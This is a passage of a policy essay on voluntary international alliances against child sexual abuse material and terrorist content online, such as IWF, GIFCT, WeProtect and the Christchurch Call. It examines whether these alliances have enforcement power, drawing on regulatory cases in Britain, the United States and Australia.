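# Voluntary international alliances against online harms: how they gained or lost enforcement power, and what this suggests for frontier AI

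## The main alliances and the harms they address

Voluntary alliances against online harms are standing groups of companies, governments or charities that cooperate against illegal or dangerous material on the internet. No law requires members to join or stay. The oldest main alliance, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), dates from 1996, when internet providers were looking for a way to keep images of child abuse off their servers. Social media companies, advertisers and dozens of governments have since formed or joined similar alliances. Some alliances built databases that companies use every day, while others produced a signed text and a series of meetings. Their results, which go back up to thirty years, are relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because governments and AI companies have begun to make similar agreements about it.

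Most of the alliances formed in response to one of two harms. The first is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse of children. IWF analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 contained CSAM or led to it, according to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. The uploader, the server and the viewers are often in different countries, so one country's police can rarely deal with all of them. Removing CSAM from one country's servers also doesn't remove it from others. Britain hosted over 18% of the world's CSAM in 1996 and hosts less than 1% today, according to IWF's *Our history*, yet INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* shows that hotlines traced suspected material to 84 countries in 2025, up from 49 in 2020. Offenders can also move between platforms, opening an account with one company after another closes theirs, and images go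 on circulating for decades. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years in files sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

The second harm is terrorist and violent extremist content, meaning material that promotes, depicts or helps organise terrorism or violent extremism. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook, which the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* describes as weaponising the internet. New Zealand's police were responsible for investigating the murders, but the video was streamed on an American company's service, and anyone watching could copy it to another site. It is harder to agree on what to remove here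 than with CSAM. INHOPE notes that national laws differ on who counts as a child and on what qualifies as abuse material, but a picture of a child's rape has no legitimate public use, whereas footage of an attack can be news as well as propaganda. The text of the Christchurch Call, the pledge that governments and companies adopted two months after the attack, does not define "terrorist and violent extremist content", and it asks companies to let users appeal against removals.

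### What a hash is

Much of the practical work against both harms depends on hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files. The same file always yields the same code, so a company that holds the code can recognise a copy of a picture without holding the picture itself. Some programs produce codes that still match after someone has resized or lightly edited the image. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed, is the best-known of these programs, and Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2021* describes how companies use such codes to catch new attempts to upload known CSAM.

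Companies share hashes because so much of what they find is a copy. Of the 29.4 million images that online services reported to NCMEC in 2025, 48% were unique; of the 26.3 million videos, 28% were. Once one organisation has identified a file, others with its hash can detect copies automatically, so fewer people have to look at it. A shared list also lets small firms rely on specialists' judgment. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they give to companies, which a start-up with no child-safety staff could hardly match. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had chosen to receive them. More than 2,000 companies are registered to send NCMEC reports, so the great majority do not receive this list, though some may get hashes from another source.

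### Companies, governments and mixtures of the two

The alliances differ in who takes part. The IWF began as an arrangement among companies, prompted by the police. In 1996 London's Metropolitan Police found indecent images of children in newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet, and told the Internet Service Providers Association. The police believed that the providers might be committing a publication offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. Talks between two government departments, the police, some providers and a charitable foundation led to the R3 Safety Net Agreement (the three Rs were rating, reporting and responsibility). Under the agreement, according to IWF, the industry set up an independent body to take complaints from the public and trace the material. Its hotline opened that December. Companies still fund the work, and IWF's *Our Members* lists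 payment bands from up to £10,000 to over £90,000. The charity's own analysts decide what is criminal.

INHOPE connects hotlines of this sort in different countries, so that a complaint made in one can reach the hotline nearest the server. Its members are hotlines rather than companies or states. INHOPE reports that a local hotline can cut removal times from as much as 41 days to as little as 1.4, but this compares the worst case with the best. In its figures for 2025 as a whole, 69% of removals took more than a week. The number of records passing through its exchange rose from about 1.06 million in 2024 to 4.78 million in 2025. Bulgaria's hotline processed 72% of the 2025 records, so the increase is probably due more to where analysts were searching than to a sudden growth in abuse.

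The Tech Coalition and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) are alliances of companies in the strict sense. INHOPE's *What is the Technology Coalition?* dates the Tech Coalition to 2006 and puts its size in 2021 at just over 20 firms, a third of its current size. The Tech Coalition says that its members fund it and that it accepts no government money. Its *Membership criteria* sets nine conditions for applicants and existing members, the first of which is that the firm has a product that child sexual exploitation could reasonably affect. The coalition's main tool is Lantern, through which companies share signals, which are pieces of information, such as web addresses, hashes or account details, that other companies can investigate. Companies had shared more than 2 million signals by the end of 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*.

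GIFCT has more political origins. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced it on 26 June 2017, and GIFCT's *Who We Are* credits two earlier projects as its foundation, the EU Internet Forum and a shared industry database of hashes. Companies had announced the database, their best-known common tool, in December 2016 at a meeting of the EU Internet Forum, according to the background note *EU Internet Forum* (2017). European officials convened that meeting. All the founders except Twitter, now X, still hold seats on the board that GIFCT's *Governance* lists for 2026. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), the third company-led group, brought advertisers, who pay for much of the internet, together with the agencies and platforms that place their advertisements.

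Alliances of governments alone are rare. One was the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online, a project of the European Commission and the US Department of Justice. It merged with a British initiative called WePROTECT, and the merged body became an independent organisation in 2020, according to the WeProtect Global Alliance. UN member states, international organisations, charities, technology companies and financial institutions are all eligible to join, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Alliance membership information*, although it had paused new applications when it last updated that page, in May 2026. The Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, of March 2020, come closest to a purely governmental product, since five governments wrote them and companies endorsed them afterwards. They are a text rather than a standing group, but governments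 and companies have treated them as one of the main voluntary instruments in the field.

The EU Internet Forum and the Christchurch Call also have mixed membership, and both bring ministers together with companies they could regulate. The Forum opened with interior ministers, Europol and senior staff of Ask.fm, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, and its declared aim was a "joint, voluntary approach" (European Commission, *EU Internet Forum*, 2015). It first addressed terrorist content, and by 2024 it also covered child sexual abuse (European Commission, *EU Internet Forum takes on the challenges posed by generative AI*, 2024). The Call started with 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*). New Zealand and France ran its secretariat for several years and then handed it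 to a private foundation (Tech Policy Press, *Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder Community*).

AI developers have already joined several of these bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere became IWF members in 2025, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among a record seven companies that joined GIFCT that year. The French developer Mistral AI joined the EU Internet Forum in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Fight against illegal content, five new organisations join EU Internet Forum*.

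The table compares the nine alliances. Membership figures come from each alliance where it publishes them, because outside counts go out of date. For example, NCMEC, a founding member of INHOPE, still lists the network as having 50 hotlines.

| Alliance | Founded | Who belongs | What members promised | What the alliance runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | 1996 | 228 companies (2025) | To help fund the charity and work with it against CSAM | A public hotline, take-down notices to British providers, a list of 3.2 million hashes |
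| INHOPE | 1999 | 57 hotlines in 52 countries (2025) | To exchange reports so that the local hotline can act | ICCAM, an exchange for web addresses of suspected CSAM |
| Tech Coalition | 2006 | 60 companies (2025) | To meet nine criteria, including steps against abuse on their own services | Lantern; Pathways, free guidance that 80 companies used in 2025 |
| WeProtect Global Alliance | 2020, from initiatives of 2012 and 2014 | Over 300 governments, companies, charities and international bodies | To announce their membership, work on the alliance's policy frameworks and report progress every two years | Summits, a members' portal, assessments of the threat |
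| EU Internet Forum | 3 December 2015 | EU ministers, EU agencies and, by Agence Europe's count, 21 companies (June 2024) | To cooperate voluntarily in detecting and addressing harmful material | Ministerial meetings, a voluntary crisis procedure |
| GIFCT | 26 June 2017 | Technology companies | To meet membership criteria and share technology and methods | A hash-sharing database, a procedure for responding to attacks |
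| Christchurch Call | 15 May 2019 | 56 governments and 19 online service providers (2024), by Tech Policy Press' count | 25 commitments, among them to prevent uploads of terrorist content and publish regular figures on removals | A foundation that convenes the supporters |
| GARM | June 2019 | Advertisers, agencies and platforms, under the World Federation of Advertisers | To use common definitions of content that advertising should not fund | Those shared definitions, until it closed in August 2024 |
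| Voluntary Principles | 5 March 2020 | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States as authors; companies as endorsers | Eleven principles on preventing, finding and reporting child sexual exploitation | Nothing of its own |

Two of the procedures in the last column are for the hours after an attack. Through GIFCT's Incident Response Framework, member companies exchange information while footage is spreading. GIFCT (2026) reports that it activated the framework 14 times in 2025 and that members added about 123,500 hashes to the shared database that year. The EU's procedure connects companies with police forces. Ministers and companies endorsed a revised version with early-warning alerts in March 2026, and it remains voluntary, according to the European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

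### The American clearing house

NCMEC belongs to several of these networks but is itself a private non-profit organisation in the United States. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from online companies and passes them to the police. Federal law requires American companies to report CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. Because the largest platforms are American and have users around the world, this law has made NCMEC the world's clearing house for these reports. In 2025, 77% of the reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories.

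The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. About 170,000 of the reports came from the public and the rest from companies. The total is not a count of crimes or victims. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of possible CSAM in AI training data, none of which contained anything that could lead police to an offender or a victim. More than a tenth of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place.

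Legal reporting duties, though, quickly affect the figures. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023. Congress made such reports compulsory in 2024, and platforms sent 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect more trafficking, but NCMEC attributes it to the new duty.

Almost nothing in the table is legally enforceable. A company can decline the hash list, stay out of Lantern, or sign the Christchurch Call and publish no figures, and no court will hear a complaint about it. Even NCMEC's requests to take material down, of which there were more than 172,000 in 2025, rely largely on the recipient's terms of service and on staff who send another notice when the first has no effect. Yet some of the nine alliances can refuse a member or cut off its access to a tool, and some include governments that could legislate.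 Whether this gives them enforcement power depends on whether a member owes a specific duty, whether someone else checks it, and whether a breach has consequences.

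## What counts as enforcement power

Enforcement power is the ability to make a member or an outsider do what it would otherwise refuse to do, because refusing would leave it worse off. This excludes help that a company would have given anyway, however valuable, and changes a company makes for its own reasons, such as a new owner or a cheaper filter. The definition is hard to apply directly because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the alliance, so the three tests serve as a substitute.

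The first test is whether a company has a specific duty, meaning one definite enough that two strangers would usually agree on whether the company had broken it. "Review every flagged video within a day" meets this test, unlike "take child safety seriously". Second, someone other than the company, such as an auditor or a regulator, has to check whether it complies. A company's own annual report counts only if someone else can verify the figures. Third, a breach has to harm the company, for example through a fine, expulsion or lost revenue. Embarrassment is a borderline case because it can do a consumer brand considerable harm and an obscure file host none, so it counts only where there is evidence of harm.

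The tests depend on each other. Suppose a company would save £2 million a year by dropping its reviews, and the penalty is £10 million. If the checker catches one breach in ten, the expected penalty is £1 million, and a company that cares only about money stops reviewing. If the checker catches half, the expected penalty is £5 million, and the company keeps reviewing. In general, the duty holds when p × c > s, where p is the chance of detection, c is the cost of a breach and s is what the company saves by refusing. A vague duty lowers p, since a checker cannot catch a breach that nobody can identify. A penalty that restrains a small firm may not restrain a large one, because the large firm can save more by refusing.

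### The scale of legalization and the governance triangle

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) addresses a related question, how legalized an international agreement is, by rating agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far the parties have given others authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, is moderately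 precise and explicitly not binding.

Precision corresponds closely to the test of a specific duty, and delegation overlaps with the test of an outside check. Legal obligation matches none of the three tests, because a club that can expel members can enforce a rule that has no legal force. The scale also has no separate dimension for the consequences of a breach. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves compliance without assuming the answer. Under delegation, they do note that some international bodies enforce norms by denying violators technical assistance or the right to take part, which is the kind of sanction a voluntary alliance is most likely to have. An alliance can therefore rank low on their scale and still have enforcement power, while a binding, precise treaty that nobody polices has little.

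Their account also explains why vague wording does more damage in an alliance than in a national statute. Courts can define "due care" over years of cases. Where no court or agency does this, the parties interpret a vague rule themselves and have every reason to do so in their own favor. A precise rule can still be lenient, though. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour might slow down more for "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. An alliance can likewise set a specific duty that every member already meets.

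*The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) provides a second map, which sorts arrangements by who controls them. The triangle's corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and an arrangement's position shows roughly how much influence each has over it. Gorwa mapped thirteen arrangements that affect online content in Europe. On this map, the state alone controls Germany's law on illegal content in social networks, firms control GIFCT, and states and firms together control the Christchurch Call.

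The triangle shows who shapes the rules, not whether companies face consequences for breaking them, but it still helps predict where an arrangement will be weak. Gorwa, following earlier work on other industries, argues that NGOs can be independent but need companies' cooperation to implement or enforce standards, while firms have the expertise and capacity but not the independence. If so, a scheme run only by firms will tend to lack an outside check, and one run only by NGOs will tend to lack a way to penalize companies.

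### Four things that resemble enforcement power

A long membership list is the feature of an alliance most easily mistaken for enforcement power. Numbers matter when the members control something that the refusing party needs. According to Gorwa, more than 400 civil society organisations endorsed a set of human rights principles on communications surveillance, but the principles were advice to governments, and none of the endorsers was a government. Another 400 signatures would not have added to the consequences for a government that ignored them.

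Technical capability is different again. The IWF keeps a list, updated twice daily, of web addresses where its analysts have confirmed CSAM. According to the IWF's *URL List*, it contained 260,699 different addresses over the course of 2025 and 6,923 on an average day. A company can start blocking with the list almost at once, but it can also ignore it. In November 2025, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, signed a new agreement with the IWF on how the charity can help it, but the regulatory duties remain Ofcom's, according to Ofcom (2026).

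The IWF also has political influence, but this gave it no power over any provider. A parliamentary committee examining Britain's draft Online Safety Bill found that the IWF had made a "persuasive case" for a formal role in regulating this material, according to IWF's *Online Safety Bill*. The minister in the House of Lords then said the government valued the IWF's work extremely highly, but rejected an amendment on its role because the change would lack ministerial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny, IWF reports.

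A large count of removed items is probably the most misleading of the four, because it looks like a result. IWF analysts acted on more web pages in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to IWF. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* explains that it issues takedown notices only for sites hosted in Britain. Britain now hosts very little of the material. For sites hosted elsewhere, IWF notifies hotlines or police abroad and sometimes, by agreement, contacts the host directly. The total therefore shows how much the analysts found, but very little about whether any host would have refused to act.

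Imagine two alliances, each with ten companies that each remove 10,000 files a year. In the first, companies remove the files because they want to and would lose nothing by stopping. In the second, a company that stopped would lose access to a shared hash database and business from advertisers that require membership. Both alliances report 100,000 removals, and no statistic distinguishes them as long as every company is willing to remove files. Then one company in each alliance gets a new owner who thinks moderation is too expensive. Removals in the first alliance fall to 90,000. In the second, if the owner would lose more than it saved by stopping, it keeps removing files and the total stays at 100,000.

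The second alliance had enforcement power all along, including the years when nobody wanted to leave. An alliance seldom has to carry out a threat that works, so one that has never expelled anyone may be very strong or quite weak. The best evidence comes from cases where a company wanted to refuse.

### Members and outsiders

An alliance's power over its members usually comes from something it can take away, such as a tool, a committee seat or the right to advertise membership. Outsiders have none of these to lose, so to influence them an alliance must control something they depend on or have a government behind it. For example, a British hosting company that ignores an IWF notice about child sexual abuse images risks prosecution under the law against distributing them, whether or not it is an IWF member.

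Blocking is harder to classify. When internet providers use the IWF's list, a listed site loses visitors even though its owner never agreed to anything. According to IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice*, the owner can appeal against the assessment. The owner can also delete the material, after which the address comes off the list. The loss of visitors gives owners of otherwise legitimate sites a real incentive to delete the material. It gives no such incentive to operators of commercial sites that exist to sell abuse images, who ignore takedown notices anyway. Blocking keeps ordinary users away from those commercial sites without making the operators do anything, which is useful but is not enforcement power as defined here.

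### Four hard cases

The providers who do the blocking are a difficult case because the IWF has some enforcement power over how they handle its list but none over whether they block. They use the list "on a voluntary basis" and choose their own blocking method, according to IWF's *URL blocking FAQs*, so the IWF can't penalise a provider for not blocking. But the licence for the list is legally binding on other points. A company must keep the list confidential and may not sell or lend it. IWF's *URL List Global Deployment Audit* (2025) also makes it mandatory to report the countries where the company uses the list, though the IWF relies on the company's own answers.

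The British government came closer to having power over blocking. In May 2006 a Home Office minister, Vernon Coaker, suggested that the government would consider further action if providers did not block voluntarily by the end of 2007, according to Pinsent Masons' *ISPs to be pressured to block child porn*. In February 2009, more than a year after that deadline, small providers were still openly refusing, arguing that the list does not stop anyone determined to find the material, while charities complained that 700,000 homes had unfiltered access, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Small ISPs reject call to filter out child abuse sites* (2009). That September, news broke of a plan to fine or even criminalise providers that did nothing. A day later it emerged that Zen Internet, a provider with long-standing doubts about the IWF, had quietly joined it. MarkJ (2009), in *Broadband ISP Zen Internet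 Joins the UK Internet Watch Foundation*, suspected a connection, but Zen would not discuss its change of mind, so the timing is the only evidence.

The Home Office dropped the plan in October 2009, saying the industry's own efforts had reached 98.6% coverage (MarkJ, 2009, *UK Government Backs Down on Forcing Broadband ISPs to Block Abuse Sites*). A filtering company then announced that 88% of British providers did not block known illegal content. The Register (2009) explained that both figures could be right. The government counted consumer connections, nearly all of which a handful of large firms supplied. The filtering company counted providers, including some 400 that served businesses, most of which apparently did not use the list. The threat may have influenced some consumer providers, but it seems to have had little effect on those serving businesses.

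Advertisers that withhold money together can pass all three tests without any law. An alliance can write specific definitions of content that advertising should not fund, as GARM did. Advertisers can check where their advertisements appear, and the platform loses revenue when they leave. But the alliance has power over an outside platform only if its members agree to leave, rather than each leaving for its own reasons, and such an agreement may raise questions under competition law. Revenue falls in either case, so telling the two apart takes evidence of what the members agreed.

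Financial pressure can make a company act when promises have not. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the state of Utah brought a case against Aylo, the operator of Pornhub. They alleged that Aylo decided to audit its sites for child sexual abuse material only in 2020, when credit card processors threatened fines or withdrawal and the press took an interest. But the processors' power was largely limited to what they noticed. According to the FTC, when one processor objected to a channel, Aylo removed it from Pornhub and its premium version but left the same content on its other sites.

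The legal basis of the Aylo case is the third hard example. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and a company's public promise can become deceptive if its conduct does not match. The FTC (1983) set out three elements in its policy statement on deception:

- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC need not show that anyone was in fact misled.
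- The FTC judges it from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about a product or service. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and also claims that significantly involve safety.

Exaggeration that ordinary consumers would not take seriously does not normally count as deception, so a claim like "We are building a kinder internet" would probably be safe. Aylo had claimed zero tolerance for CSAM and said that it used fingerprinting to stop people uploading removed material again. According to the complaint, it did not review videos until they had at least 16 flags, the fingerprinting failed, and banned uploaders could return with a different email address and username. The settlement's terms are much more specific than Aylo's promises. Aylo must run a prevention programme and verify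 the age and consent of performers. Independent auditors will check its compliance every two years for ten years, and Aylo must pay $5 million at once and a further $10 million if it violates the order, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Voluntary codes can acquire legal force in a similar way. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over its tracking of users of Apple's Safari browser. According to the FTC, the statements at issue included Google's claim that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members must follow a code on data collection. JD Supra's *Google Settles Further Privacy Claims* explains that the code mattered because an earlier settlement had barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with any privacy programme. The FTC would have had a weaker case on that ground against a member without such an order, though Section 5 would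 still have applied.

Throughout, the enforcement power belongs to the regulator, not the alliance. A specific promise to consumers meets the test of a specific duty, but the outside check begins only when the FTC investigates, and the consequences are uncertain until there is an order. It takes judgment to decide whether a promise was factual and whether it reached consumers, since a pledge made to ministers at a summit may not affect anyone's choice of product. The rule also punishes companies only when their conduct doesn't match their words, so a cautious company can protect itself by promising less.

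Private pressure from a government, with no written rule, can meet the definition of enforcement power but fail the tests for it. An official tells a company that ministers would like certain material removed, and the company removes it because it fears a new law. No text sets out a duty, no outsider can check compliance, and nobody has fixed the consequence of refusing, yet the government has made the company do something it would have refused. Gorwa argues that companies' participation in EU codes may not be wholly voluntary for this reason, though they also gain a say in their own regulation. It seems fair to credit a government with enforcement power here only if there is evidence of a particular demand, a threatened consequence and a change in conduct. Even then, this kind of power is worse for the public. ISPA, the British internet providers' association, welcomed the requirement that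 a court approve formal blocking orders, but a company that receives a quiet request has no order to challenge.

### Learning without penalties

Some scholars would say that enforcement power is the wrong measure, because alliances work mainly by teaching members and changing what they regard as normal, not by penalising them. Abbott and colleagues note a long debate between a "managerial" school, which plays down enforcement, and one that emphasises it. They accept that even non-binding declarations can shape conduct over time and lead to harder rules, and that parties comply out of concern for reciprocity and reputation. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that softer arrangements have advantages and that states and companies often prefer them.

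The best example in this field is the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics to deal with government demands to remove content and hand over user data. Google began publishing figures on government takedown requests in 2010, and Facebook followed in 2013 after joining. Such reports are now standard in the industry, and Gorwa thinks the initiative helped make them so.

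The objection may well be right about how much harm alliances prevent. Few companies want CSAM on their servers, and showing a small firm how to use a hash list probably removes more of it than threatening the firm would. The three tests measure only whether an alliance can hold a party to its duty once that duty conflicts with the party's interests. An alliance that fails them may still do a great deal of good, and passing them doesn't rule out harm, since an alliance may, for instance, force members to remove lawful speech.

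The Global Network Initiative offers little evidence about whether an alliance can enforce its norms when compliance becomes expensive. Its members accept independent audits, and its board can put a company under a 120-day special review. But while its founders were negotiating, Congress was considering a bill that would have made American firms follow US free speech norms abroad. Learning, outside checks and fear of legislation could each explain the companies' behavior, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered. Publishing a table of government requests was also fairly cheap, and may even have helped the companies resist those requests, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if a shared norm required them to give up a profitable product.

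## Declarations: WeProtect, the Voluntary Principles and the Christchurch Call

A declaration is a public promise that no outsider checks and that carries no set penalty if broken. Three of the nine alliances have produced mainly declarations. WeProtect Global Alliance encourages governments to respond better to online child sexual abuse, and the Voluntary Principles cover how companies deal with the same problem. The Christchurch Call commits governments and companies to act against terrorist and violent extremist content.

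### WeProtect's model for governments

At the end of 2024 WeProtect had 321 members, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *2024 year in review* (2025), and 103 of them were governments, more than half the world's total. Members' promise to report progress every two years is specific enough to pass the first test, because a member either sends a report or doesn't, but what counts as progress is much less clear. The alliance's main policy framework, the Model National Response, describes the capabilities a country needs to prevent child sexual abuse online and respond to it. WeProtect offers it as guidance, so a government can adopt the parts it likes.

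Governments in WeProtect mostly assess themselves. WeProtect and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, built a tool that governments use to rate their own capabilities on a scale from "building" to "maturity", according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Annual Review 2023*. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, a charity in the alliance, has also used the framework to assess countries. This is closer to an outside check, but members don't promise to accept one. A poor rating carries no penalty. WeProtect planned to use the ratings to decide where members need more support, which gives governments some reason to rate themselves honestly but doesn't push them to improve quickly.

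Most of the evidence on uptake comes from a survey WeProtect ran among its own members in 2023. Of the respondents, 96% said membership had a positive impact on their work by changing policy or practice. The question covered an organisation's own practice as well as national policy, so a charity that had rewritten a training course could answer yes. While 75% of respondents called the Model National Response useful, only 60% had used it to guide their work, so at least 15% called it useful without having used it that way. Satisfied members were probably also more likely to reply.

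Named countries are better evidence. Thailand, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Colombia confirmed in 2023 that they had used the framework to shape their national strategies, and in November 2024 officials from Kazakhstan and Namibia told a conference in Bogotá how they had used it. Other governments may have done so without reporting it. But use of the framework does not prove that the alliance made a government act, since the government may already have wanted a strategy and found a good template.

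WeProtect's summit in Abu Dhabi in December 2024 drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Its taskforce of government members drew 13 countries that April and 27 in December, just before the summit. The alliance's strategy ran to the end of 2025, and in May 2026 it was not taking new applications. It remains a large network that can bring ministers together and offer them a plan, but it has no power over what they do afterwards.

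### The Voluntary Principles and Australia's compulsory questions

WeProtect also promotes the Voluntary Principles, which grew out of a meeting between ministers and technology companies in London on 30 July 2019. The five governments that wrote them consulted six leading technology companies before publishing the text in March 2020, according to the Home Office's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*. The eleven principles cover CSAM, livestreamed abuse, grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), victim protection, and industry transparency and reporting. The governments made the principles flexible so that companies of any size and type could adopt them.

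Any company can endorse the principles at any time, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, calls them "entirely voluntary commitments". It asks endorsers to email WeProtect so that the governments can publicise their support. Although the principles cover transparency, endorsers do not have to report to anyone by any date, and nobody checks whether they follow the principles. The flexible wording lets each company decide what the principles require of it, so outsiders have little to check and nothing to penalise. In March 2022 ministers from the five countries marked the second anniversary with a statement.

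Australia, one of the five authors, could by then require companies to disclose what they were doing. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send a company a transparency notice containing questions it must answer or face a civil penalty. The questions concern the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's list of reasonable steps for keeping users safe. The first results, in December 2022, covered Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and Omegle, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. Results for Google, Twitter, TikTok, Twitch and Discord followed in October 2023. In July 2024 eSafety told eight companies to report every six months for two years. A company can comply with its notice by admitting that it has no safeguard, although separate Australian codes and standards do require companies to act.

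Some companies turned out not to know basic facts about their own services. YouTube and Apple had not tracked how many user reports of child sexual abuse they received and could not say how long they took to respond, according to Reuters' *Australia regulator says YouTube, others 'turning a blind eye' to child abuse* (2025). Many of the gaps that eSafety had found in 2022 and 2023 were still there, the regulator said in *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*. Livestreamed abuse had been a subject of the Voluntary Principles since 2020. Yet in the second half of 2025 Microsoft was the only one of the seven remaining companies with tools to detect live abuse in video calls, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*. (The eighth, Skype, had closed in May.)

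eSafety's third report, published in July 2026, focused on sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's intimate images, usually to get money. Offenders often follow scripts, so software can search messages for typical phrases and flag likely cases for staff to review. eSafety calls this language analysis. The table shows the regulator's findings for July to December 2025. WhatsApp, which also had to report, had no tool for detecting live abuse in video calls.

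| Company | Gaps on sexual extortion | What the company did have |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | No proactive detection on iMessage; users could not report a threat in the app unless someone had sent an image | Blurring of nude images, on by default for users whose accounts showed that they were under 18 |
| Discord | No language analysis, after it dropped a trial; no way to report from inside a video or voice call | Alerts to teenagers about messages from unfamiliar users; a model for finding groups engaged in extortion |
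| Google | No proactive detection on Meet, Chat or Messages; a long and complicated reporting form | Language analysis on YouTube |
| Meta | On Messenger and Instagram's direct messages, language analysis only of public channels and reported material | Language analysis by default on Facebook, Instagram and Threads |
| Microsoft | No proactive detection on Teams | Language analysis on Xbox |
| Snap | Language analysis only of material that users had reported | Blocks on search terms and usernames that suggest extortion |

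Companies have a reasonable excuse for some of these gaps. iMessage and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message and makes scanning much harder. Discord said that the tool in its trial was not accurate enough. Encryption does not explain the gap on Teams, which does not encrypt messages end to end by default. eSafety had also given several of the companies the scripts and fake images that extortion gangs commonly use. Companies tend to leave free tools unused when there is no penalty for ignoring them, and in February 2026 eSafety complained that these companies were still not using the material.

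Some things improved between the first and second reports. The time Snap's moderators took to decide on a report of CSAM fell from an hour and a half to 11 minutes, and the time such material stayed available on Snapchat fell from 3 hours 21 minutes to 18 minutes. Microsoft widened its scanning for known material in OneDrive and Outlook. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, called the changes "more incremental than monumental". It may have helped that the companies knew the same questions would come back every six months, but they might have made the changes anyway, and eSafety has no comparison group to test this.

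Companies could be fined for not complying with the notices, but enforcement took years. Google gave generic answers to specific questions and received a formal warning. Twitter, which merged into X Corp in March 2023, left some answers blank. eSafety demanded A$610,500 in October 2023, and X went to court instead of paying, arguing that the notice had lapsed because Twitter no longer existed as a company. X lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025 (eSafety, *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*). It then admitted the breach (Federal Court of Australia, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, 2026). The judge imposed the A$650,000 penalty the parties had agreed, close to the maximum of A$687,500 (AAP, *X Corp fined $650k over child abuse notice failure*). X also had to pay A$100,000 towards the commissioner's costs (AP, *Australian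 judge fines X $465,000 for online safety breach*).

Detection was certain because anyone can see that a box is blank. But the penalty was tiny for a company of X's size, and it came more than three years after the notice. A large company with something embarrassing to hide might well prefer to pay. eSafety now warns that ignoring a notice can bring penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, which would make that choice less attractive if a court ever imposed them for long.

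The regulator also depends on what companies tell it. After eSafety published X's answers, the company corrected one about detecting livestreamed abuse, which it said was an inadvertent error. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 Inman Grant said company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and called for regulators to be able to examine the systems themselves. Compulsory answers are only a partial check, but a much better one than an endorsement.

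### The Christchurch Call

The Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge against terrorist and violent extremist content online, contains five commitments for governments, seven for online service providers and thirteen that they share. Several are hard to break. Governments promise to "consider appropriate action" against the use of online services to spread such content, and to encourage the media to apply ethical standards. One shared commitment only acknowledges that supporters may wish to cooperate on other kinds of harmful content. By March 2025, Australia had supported the Call for almost six years. That month eSafety, its online safety regulator, published companies' answers to compulsory questions about terrorist and violent extremist content, according to eSafety's list of notices.

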